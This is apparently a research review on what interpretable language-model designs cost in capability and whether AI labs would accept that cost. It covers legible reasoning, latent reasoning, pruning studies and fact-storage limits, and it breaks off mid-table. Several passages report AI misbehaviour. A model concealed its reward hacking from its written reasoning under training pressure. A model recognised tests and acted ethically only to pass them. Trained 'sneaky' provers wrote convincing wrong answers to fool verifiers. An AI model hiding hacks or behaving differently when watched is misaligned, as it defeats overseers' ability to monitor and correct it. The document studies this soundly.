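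The second solution is correct but slightly less convincing than average, and it gets a lower reward than the third, which is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness because the opposite priority made training less stable, though they may not have tuned that alternative well.

The two roles also shared one set of weights. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because the model was learning to write wrong solutions at the same time. The prover trained only for correctness was not also trained to write wrong solutions. A fairer baseline would be a model trained in both roles without the verifier's score.

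The verifier's size also affects the prover's performance and readability. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard for people to read. With a verifier only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to read. We can't assume the 20-point loss applies to other subjects, since the study used only school mathematics. The researchers also expected that a better method might avoid some or all of the loss.

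### Solving first and explaining afterwards

They suggested a better method, in which one model reasons without readability constraints and another is trained to turn the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built this system. They trained a solver based on Llama 2 7B only to get the right answer. They then trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite each solution so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check it, with a penalty for changing the answer.

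| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing only about two answers in the whole test. This is strong evidence that rewriting need not reduce accuracy on these problems, but weaker evidence that the ordinary game lowers accuracy by 35 points. The prover in Kim and Lee's version of that game could not reason before writing its solution, which they name as another possible main cause of the loss.

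Kim and Lee saw that the text became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't test whether people could check the translations.

Translation also replaces the solver's original reasoning with a rewritten solution. A clear solution may be all a teacher needs to check whether an answer is right, but someone checking whether the solver followed a biased hint would need the original reasoning, and nothing requires the translator to preserve it. Because the translator must keep the solver's answer, it may write a tidy argument for a wrong one. Every answer also requires running a second model, so part of the legibility tax becomes extra computation.

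### Paying in computation

A large model may need few written steps to solve a problem, which leaves little to read. A developer could instead use a smaller model that reasons for longer and reaches the same accuracy. Researchers at OpenAI call the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax", where monitorability is how well a reader can detect something about a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test, from its reasoning.

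If the computation per token is proportional to a model's parameters P, and T is the number of tokens it writes, the tax is roughly

(P_small × T_small) / (P_large × T_large) − 1

For example, if a model is a quarter the size of another but writes six times as many tokens, it needs 50% more computation. If it writes only four times as many, it needs the same amount.

The amount of extra reasoning a smaller model needs to match a larger one should vary by task. In a long calculation, the smaller model can write down steps that the larger one does internally. But it may never match the larger model on questions about rare facts, because reasoning can't recover a fact that the model didn't store.

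*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares checkpoints of small reasoning models and finds a weak relationship between capability and monitorability that changes with the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, checkpoints that were better at mathematics also had more monitorable mathematical reasoning, but the relationship was negative in several other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, it was negative for mathematics and positive for code. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. Because the checkpoints were trained differently, these correlations don't show that monitorability itself caused the loss.

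Training pressure on written reasoning can make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that applied such pressure. The model used terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward) 61% less often, but the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

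### What could a model gain by reasoning in vectors?

All these models still reason in words. Latent reasoning replaces the words with the model's internal vectors. A model normally picks one token at each step and takes it as input for the next. In a common form of latent reasoning, the model skips that choice and uses its final vector as the next input. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 numbers can carry far more. If vectors make a model better at some task, the gain measures what it gives up by reasoning in text.

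Replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning, which uses vectors instead of text, has brought little gain in accuracy on school mathematics. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier latent methods matched written reasoning in very small models but fell behind above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. The paper's method, LOTUS, runs a block of vectors through the same model several times, improving all the reasoning steps in parallel. Training compares each vector with the corresponding token of a written solution. At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS came within 1 point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did better on average on other mathematics tests.

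LOTUS's thinking phase was 2.5 times as fast as reasoning written in short mathematical expressions and 6.9 times as fast as reasoning in ordinary sentences. Sentences are usually easier for people to read, but the user waits longer for them. The saving in total computation may be smaller than the saving in time, because LOTUS processes many vectors at once. Fan and colleagues could also recover most of the intended steps from the vectors, so reasoning without text needn't be completely opaque.

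Reasoning in vectors, called latent reasoning, can also improve accuracy when a model must keep its output short. With a limit of 512 tokens, the method in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 33.3% to 38.0%, from 43.2% to 60.7%, and from 70.0% to 77.2%. The limit probably cuts off many written solutions before they reach an answer, so the gains are little evidence of what written reasoning can do with enough space. In another comparison, latent reasoning beat Qwen3's mode without written reasoning by only 1.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 1.0 point at 4 billion.

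Keeping reasoning readable is more likely to hurt performance on problems that require searching through many possibilities. A model might represent several options at once in a vector, but in a chain of thought it has to write them out one after another. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning in vectors can outperform reasoning in text on tasks that benefit from backtracking or exploring several paths together.

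*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compares written and latent reasoning in tiny four-layer models. Each problem listed links such as "A is B", and the model had to choose which of two items could be reached from a starting point. The models trained on chains of 3 to 6 links, and both kinds of reasoning did well at those lengths. On chains of 7 to 12 links, the two latent models did best and the written-reasoning model did worst, below even a model that answered directly.

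The written model's failure may be partly due to the problems it was trained on. Cheng and Zhang tried to remove surface clues to the answer, but they later found that some remained. The written model had learned to choose its first step partly by counting the links into and out of each option, and after a wrong first step the later steps are usually wrong too. These models were also small and trained from scratch on one puzzle, so we can infer little from them about a large model that can write "that didn't work" and try another path.

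A model that can reason in vectors may not do so. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined four latent methods in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. On a similar logic puzzle, three of the four did about as well with no latent steps, so they must have found a shortcut. On GSM8K, one method still got about 30% right without latent steps. The vectors could represent several options, but the models tended to discard some before exploring them properly. High accuracy from a latent model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning in vectors produced it.

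Written reasoning seems to help with programming in a way that computing with vectors doesn't. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a coding model that passes its vectors through the same layers twice. Further training to write out its reasoning raised its LiveCodeBench score by 26.9 points. The second pass alone had added less than 10 points on such tasks, and written reasoning hadn't helped the single-pass version. The last result is surprising, given how much written reasoning has helped other models with code, and may reflect how the researchers trained that version.

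An agent that can reason in either text or vectors uses text selectively. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter search agent reasoned in vectors on about 90% of its turns for simple factual questions, but on 59% and 75% for two sets of harder questions. It used text most often on its first turn, when it had to break a question into parts. These percentages don't show how much accuracy the agent would lose if it had to write out every step.

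## Which capabilities are lost first, and must they be?

Published comparisons of interpretable language models cover too few tasks to show directly which skills are lost first. But we can use what each design restricts to predict which skills it puts at risk, and check those predictions against experiments that shrink or damage ordinary models.

### What each constraint should damage

Under superposition theory, a model without enough room for all its features drops the rare and unimportant ones first. Suppose knowing a fact about a minor politician reduces the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, while knowing a pattern of grammar reduces it by 0.1 nats on one token in a hundred. The pattern then reduces the average loss 200 times as much as the fact. A model whose design leaves too little room for features, such as SoLU without its LayerNorm, should therefore lose rare facts long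 before it loses grammar. Less common languages and rarely used programming libraries are at risk for the same reason.

Restricting the connections between tokens may impair recall from the context, but the damage should depend on the kind of restriction. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text in the Zoology study, so the connections behind recall reduce average loss substantially, and training will probably keep them if a design only limits the number of connections. A design that stops attention heads from exchanging information is riskier, because training can't restore that exchange by giving up something else.

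A concept bottleneck will probably blur distinctions that its list of concepts doesn't name. If the list contains "contract law" but nothing about shipping, a strict bottleneck can't pass on that a contract concerns a ship unless some combination of other concepts implies it. Rewarding readable reasoning probably won't affect the model's factual knowledge, and will probably do the most harm on problems where the best route to the answer is long or hard for a reader to follow.

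### What pruned and smaller models lose

The best-known test of the first two predictions is *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), which removed growing shares of the weights from six ordinary models with up to 33 billion parameters. Its main pruning method goes through a trained model layer by layer, cuts the weights whose removal changes the layer's output least, and adjusts the rest to compensate, without further training.

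The researchers chose tasks that differ in where the answer comes from. In closed-book questions, the model has to remember a fact from training. In open-book questions, the prompt includes a passage with the answer. A third set gives a passage with a false answer, and a model that answers from memory instead is marked wrong. In the last set, the model sees 32 labeled lists of four numbers and has to work out the rule and label a new list. The table shows how much of the model the researchers could remove before average accuracy over four models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

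| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Passage in the prompt | 50% |
| Natural Questions, open-book | Passage in the prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA, made-up answers | Passage that contradicts training | 70% |
| Linear rule or small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
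| Decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

The models lost facts first, as predicted. Recall from the prompt held up much better, which fits the idea that a model with few connections keeps those used for such recall. Some scores rose. One pruned model did 9.7% better on the made-up answers, perhaps because a model that has lost the true answer more readily uses a false one.

The thresholds for the last two rows are probably too loose. When a rule has two labels, guessing gets half the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a 5% relative drop would be 3.5 points, more than a sixth of its 20-point margin over guessing. The question-answering rows, on which the argument mostly depends, don't have this problem because a model is unlikely to guess a name correctly.

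Smaller models trained from scratch lost capabilities in the same order. These were OPT models, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered scores on closed-book questions by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion stayed within 5% of the largest on open-book questions. The paper puts the limit for facts at a 30% reduction in size, whether by pruning or by training a smaller model. But the next model below 30 billion parameters had 13 billion, a 57% reduction, so only the pruning results can support the 30% figure.

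Jin and colleagues also pruned the attention and feed-forward weights separately in a 13-billion-parameter model. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, but the two had about the same effect on learning a linear rule. If this holds for interpretable designs, those that change the feed-forward layers should do the most harm to factual recall.

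### Arithmetic and hard problems go early too

More recent work also finds that facts are among the first things lost, but that other skills are lost early too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the feed-forward weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, removing directions that few inputs use. They found these directions by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many inputs share have high average curvature, so they removed those with low curvature.

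Average loss on general text rose by 0.18 nats. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on each group of benchmarks.

| Skill | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Open-book questions | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

Among facts, accuracy fell most for the rare ones. For the chief executives of companies, one of the least common relations, it fell by 78% of its original value, while for common relations, such as a country's largest city, it changed by a few points at most. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier model with different training data.

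Nothing in superposition theory suggested that arithmetic would fall so far. On one school problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises sums or calculates them with directions that are used for little else. Either way, arithmetic would behave like a collection of rare facts.

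The edit is a harsh test of the prediction because it is designed to remove whatever matters least on average. The researchers also picked the layers and settings that best suppressed memorised text. A model trained under a constraint could adapt to it and keep skills that this model lost because it had no chance to adapt.

Hard reasoning can also collapse early. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) pruned models that write long chains of thought. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. MuSiQue questions come without any text, so the model must recall several linked facts to answer them.

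| Weights removed | MuSiQue (linked facts) | AIME (competition mathematics) | FOLIO (logic) | Temporal Sequences (schedules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Scores fell first on MuSiQue, which tests linking facts, and next on AIME, which tests competition mathematics, well before they fell on the easier reasoning tasks. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the mathematics score fell first, since its MuSiQue score started at 1% and could barely drop. These results come from single runs, AIME has only 30 problems, and MuSiQue scores start so low that a few questions make a large difference.

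A small general loss of reliability can sharply lower a model's performance on long problems, even without any specific damage to reasoning. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, it finishes 61% of its solutions without a mistake. At 97% per step, it finishes 22%. The same loss would barely show on a short benchmark.

### How many facts fit in a model?

Facts are hard to preserve because each one needs its own storage. A rule of grammar applies to millions of sentences, but knowing where one person was born is little help in predicting facts about anyone else. A counting argument makes this storage limit exact.

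A set of n unrelated yes-or-no facts can have 2ⁿ different patterns of answers, and a model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) different functions. To be able to store any of these patterns, the model needs cW to be at least n, so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument for ordinary transformers.

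Experiments agree that a model's capacity for facts is proportional to its parameter count, but they differ on the rate. Allen-Zhu trained models on artificial facts and found that they store about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models and puts the range at 2 to 4. Recording which of 1,024 equally likely cities someone was born in takes 10 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model could hold 200 million birthplaces. If a constraint reduced its capacity to that of a model 30% smaller, it could hold 60 million fewer.

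These figures assume a lot of repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that models store 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its models could hardly memorise facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes through the data. A model can therefore lack a rare fact because it was trained on it too few times, even if it had room to store it.

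Whether a constraint must make a model lose facts depends on which of these limits the model has reached. Allen-Zhu estimates that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, which suggests that a model of that size has room to spare. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters. A constraint on storage pushes facts out if the model is short of room. If the model has instead seen some facts too few times, the constraint may do no harm unless it also slows learning, and showing the model rare facts more often could recover some of them.

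### Do extra experts help memory more than reasoning?

The experts in Monet, MoE-X and Schug's design add room for facts with little extra computation per token, so such designs might avoid losing facts but do worse on other tasks.

Jelassi and colleagues proved a version of this for one-layer models. To memorise n random sequences of dimension m, a mixture of experts needs to use only about √(nm) parameters at a time, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million sequences of dimension 100, it needs about 10,000, while an ordinary model needs about a million. But to find whether two points in a graph share a neighbour, the layer must be wide enough to compare all the connections at once, and below a certain width no number of experts is enough. With the same total parameters, a model with 64 experts is only an eighth as wide as an ordinary one.

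Models trained on 65 billion tokens of real text showed the same split. With equal total parameters, mixtures of experts roughly matched ordinary models on world-knowledge questions while using far fewer parameters per token, but they did worse on common sense and mathematics.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of experts from 8 to 256 in models trained on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, average loss kept falling and TriviaQA scores kept improving, but GSM8K scores improved only up to a point and then sometimes got worse. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Neither later reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering closed the gap.

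A shortage of data was part of the problem. Mathematics performance peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or a little over 6 billion total parameters on this dataset, and more text might have moved that peak. The line between memory and reasoning is also less clear than the two papers suggest, since Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as reasoning and Nakamura and colleagues count it as memory.

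Testing interpretable designs with very many experts on mathematics is therefore at least as important as testing them on facts, but the evaluations of Monet and of Schug's design did not include mathematics.

### What the interpretable designs have shown so far

The table sets the predictions beside both kinds of evidence. A blank means that none of the studies described here measured the skill.

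| Capability | Prediction | Pruned or edited ordinary models | Interpretable designs | Strength of evidence on the designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Fall early if features compete for room | Fall early | SoLU lower on TriviaQA | Very weak: no repeated runs |
| School and exam knowledge | Falls later than rare facts | | Monet 1 to 2 points lower on MMLU | Moderate |
| Recall from the prompt | Falls if a design restricts routes between tokens | Survives moderate pruning | | |
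| Distinctions missing from a concept list | Fall in a strict bottleneck | | | |
| Arithmetic | None | Falls early | SoLU higher | Very weak: no repeated runs |
| Multi-step mathematics | Falls if solutions must suit a weak reader | Hard problems fall early | 60% against 80% for checkable solutions | Moderate, for school mathematics only |
| Common sense | Changes little | Mostly survives | Monet 2 to 5 points lower on HellaSwag | Moderate |
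| Code | Rare libraries fall early | | Slightly lower with a reward for using one language | Weak: one small model |
| Less common languages | Fall early | | Lower when the model must reason in the user's language | Weak: one small model |

Steerling-8B is missing because it has no matched baseline. The row on concept lists is blank because the test of a strict bottleneck on children's stories did not separate text about listed concepts from other text.

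Monet lost more points on common sense than on exam knowledge, which seems to contradict the prediction, but for its largest vertical model the order reverses after allowing for the floor effect on MMLU. Neither benchmark concentrates on rare facts, so this is only weak evidence. The blank row for recall is the most surprising gap, because the tests take little compute and recall is the skill that other architecture changes have damaged most clearly.

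### Rudin's case against a trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption behind all these predictions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They argue that in practice interpretability often makes the final system more accurate, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in it and in the data.

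The mathematical part of the argument starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Together, these models form the Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why a large set should contain simple models. If a complicated curve fits the data well and the set is large, the set also includes every curve within some distance of that one. Simple curves can approximate complicated ones closely, so some of the curves within that distance are likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set is guaranteed to contain simple models.

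Noise in the data enlarges the set of models that predict about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model can find little real pattern that a simple one misses, and the data can't show which is better. Rudin used decades of messy records to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results. Engineers could also read the simple model and point out errors in the data. Similarly, COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether people will reoffend, can take more than 130 inputs but seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables.

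### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of past offences, means something on its own. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin again argues from noisy problems such as loans, criminal risk and healthcare. She counts language and vision as non-noisy, says the effect may be weaker there, and acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate both. Rudin and colleagues do point to image classifiers that became more interpretable without losing accuracy, but classifying an image requires far less stored knowledge than predicting text.

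Noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce. A hospital may have a few thousand patients, too few to tell whether a complicated pattern is real. Text is noisy too, because a sentence can continue in many ways, but a language model trains on trillions of tokens, enough for most of the noise to average out and for small improvements to show. Many of the facts a model needs aren't noisy at all. The capital of Australia, for example, is the same in every document that gets it right.

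Language models have something like a Rashomon set, since different architectures and random seeds can reach nearly the same average loss. But models in this set can differ widely in what they can do, as the birth-year test showed. A developer who picks the most readable model from a set defined by average loss may get one that has lost recall. Showing that interpretability requires no loss of capability would take a smaller set, containing only models that do equally well on every task that matters.

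By the counting argument, no small model can hold a large number of unrelated facts, whatever its design, but a larger model could hold them and still be readable. A telephone directory, for example, holds as much as any network trained to memorise it, and anyone can look up an entry and check it. Rudin and colleagues similarly accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, but deny that it is the same thing as interpretability. For language models, this favours large, well-organised designs over small ones.

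Even if a readable model of equal ability exists, training has to find it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that the best models need not face a trade-off just because developers write it into the training objective. The warning is fair, but the search is much harder for language models than for decision trees. In 2021, the best methods for finding optimal trees could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no variables within about ten minutes. Nobody can search the possible settings of billions of weights that way, so developers depend on whatever solution training reaches.

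### Single-meaning neurons at no loss

Small networks can perform equally well but differ in readability. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, while others had mostly neurons that respond to only one. In the most readable of these networks, 503 features each had exactly one neuron to themselves and another five had two.

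The researchers could also steer training towards the readable solutions by starting each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, at about −1. This keeps the neuron inactive unless its feature is clearly present. On a harder task, which required the absolute values of the features, the more readable networks even had lower loss.

These networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas a language model has fewer neurons than features. Superposition theory gives the least reason to expect a drop in performance when neurons outnumber features. Adding enough neurons to give every feature its own would take much more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce that computation by making the networks sparse, but their simple attempts raised the loss substantially.

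In their training runs, when some features were much rarer than others, the number of single-meaning neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. The networks were still learning the rare features, which barely affected the average loss. If language models behave the same way, a developer who stops training when the loss looks flat could miss rare facts that the model would have learned in a longer run.

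Single-meaning features may also bring gains. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained some image networks in the ordinary way and others with a method that encourages each feature to have one meaning. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them with increasing shares of wrong labels. The results below are for an image set with 100 categories.

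| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Single-meaning features | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | −0.1 |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | +5.9 |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | +13.7 |

With correct labels, the single-meaning features gave no gain, and on a second collection they were 1.7 points worse. Their advantage grew with label noise, probably because a classifier built on cleanly separated features has fewer ways to fit wrong labels. This agrees with Rudin's account, in which simpler models do as well or better when the data are noisy.

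Developers rarely train on mostly mislabeled data, but they often fine-tune a finished language model on a few thousand examples, which carries a real risk of overfitting. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a method that keeps the changes to each feature sparse. The model improved at the new tasks and kept more of its earlier safety training than it did with the standard method. Because Llama 2 7B has ordinary polysemantic neurons throughout, the test compares ways of fine-tuning a model and doesn't show whether one built from single-meaning neurons would be more robust.

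## Would AI labs accept the cost?

A lab would want to know how an interpretable design would affect its budget, schedule and sales. No one has published these effects for any of the designs, but the effective size multiplier allows a rough estimate.

### Extra compute

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on the compute to train an ordinary model and wants an interpretable one with the same average loss. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the interpretable model needs 1/m² times as much compute, where m is the multiplier. Suppose also that the lab's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows fourfold a year. A design that needs four times the compute would then cost $400 million to train and set the lab back by a year. The budget and the growth rate are invented.

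| Effective size multiplier | Compute for equal loss | Added to a $100 million run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.11 times | $11 million | 1 month |
| 0.79 | 1.59 times | $59 million | 4 months |
| 0.70 | 2.04 times | $104 million | 6 months |
| 0.50 | 4 times | $300 million | 12 months |

The first row shows the worst result for SoLU with its LayerNorm, and the last two rows show the low and high ends of the range for SoLU without it. A weight-sparse model would need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, so it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion and set the lab back by three to five years.

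The lab also pays for the design every time someone uses the model, so the added cost grows with use. With a multiplier of 0.79, the interpretable model has to be about 1.26 times as large as the ordinary one to match its loss, so each token costs about 1.26 times as much to generate. If serving the ordinary model costs $400 million over its lifetime, the design adds $104 million, which is more than it adds to the cost of training.

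### Months behind the frontier

A lab could also keep its budget and release a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a design lowered a model's score by 5 points, the lab would be behind by

5/14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

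A 5-point loss could take a lab from first place to third. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If every new model lost the same 5 points, the lab would stay about four months behind, but if the loss grew with scale, it would fall further behind with each generation. So it matters a lot whether Madsen and colleagues are right that their concept module causes only a small, fixed loss. Their evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones labs sell.

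The conversion is rough because the frontier moves in jumps when labs release models. The index is also an average, so it has the same weakness as average loss.

### Which skills bring in money

Average loss weights each skill by its share of tokens, but a lab would weight it by revenue. If r_k is the revenue from task k, d_k the number of points lost on it, and s_k the share of that revenue that leaves for each point lost, then

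lost revenue = Σ r_k s_k d_k

Suppose a lab earns $500 million a year from coding and $20 million from answering factual questions, and loses 1% of a task's revenue for each point its model's score drops on that task. A 5-point drop would then cost $25 million a year on coding and $1 million on factual questions. The real difference may be larger, because a software company can try two models on its own code and quickly switch to the better one.

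A loss in coding ability is also harder to repair than a loss of factual knowledge. A model that lacks a fact can look it up with a search tool, as long as it can still recall information from its prompt. When a coding model fails, somebody has to find the mistake. Suppose each failure takes an engineer an hour, at $100, and the share of tasks the model completes drops from 80% to 75%. The average task then costs the customer another $5 in wages. If the ordinary model costs $2 a task, the customer would lose money by switching to the interpretable one even if it were free.

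Labs have another reason to protect coding: they use their own models to build the next ones. But the published comparisons of SoLU and Monet with ordinary models don't show how either design would affect a lab's most valuable product.

### What researchers at the labs have said

Researchers who build interpretable models have mostly expected labs to refuse. Elhage and colleagues, including Amodei, wrote in 2022 that companies were unlikely to adopt a design widely if it significantly hurt performance. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and with a less efficient design a company would have to spend millions more for a model that was no better. The researchers called this "a tough sell", even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic. They thought a small loss in performance might be worth accepting for a large gain in interpretability.

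Gao and colleagues at OpenAI think their weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They would still like to train larger ones because researchers could learn from them.

These are researchers' opinions, not company policy, but the interpretability teams at two leading labs have since chosen other work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up its ambition to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress with proxy tasks, tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal. They don't rule out that the older ambition could succeed with more time.

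One reason Nanda and colleagues give is that their measures of success, in hindsight, taught them little. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they used. When the team turned to a practical test, they expected a classifier built on sparse, readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The same concern applies to other interpretable designs, because researchers usually support them with similar internal measures, such as the share of neurons with one clear meaning or the number of nodes in a circuit. A lab asked to spend $59 million would want to see the design catch a problem that cheaper methods miss.

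Interpretability methods that don't require a specially designed model have already caught some misaligned behaviour. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. The version that customers used lost no capability.

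Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A new architecture would be hard to deliver in that time, because a lab would have to prove it on small models and then on larger ones before building a product on it.

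Yet Lindsey also suggests that labs may come to value interpretability more, because they will have to examine a model's internals if they can learn less from what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has so far responded by developing tools that inspect the activations of the models it already trains.

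### Perhaps ordinary models are readable enough

Labs' willingness to adopt interpretable designs also depends on how hard ordinary models are to interpret, and some researchers now think the field has exaggerated this difficulty. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that first made networks look tangled. Those neurons came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Developers have since changed such architectures to help deep layers learn, not to make them interpretable. With those changes, and with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

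Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary open-weight model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

If this is right, a lab has little reason to use extra compute to make neurons readable. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks. SoLU's remaining features seemed to be hidden in those weak activations. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

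*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects ordinary neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and how they affect the output, then uses them for practical tasks. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. An interpretable design has to improve on what these neurons can already do in an ordinary model.

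### What labs have already given up for safety

Labs do sometimes accept disadvantages that competitors could exploit. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

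A rate of 14 index points a year lets us convert these periods into points and compare them with the loss from an interpretable design. The third row is a wait that Amodei wants the law to require before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

| Measure | Time | Index points at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 0.5 |
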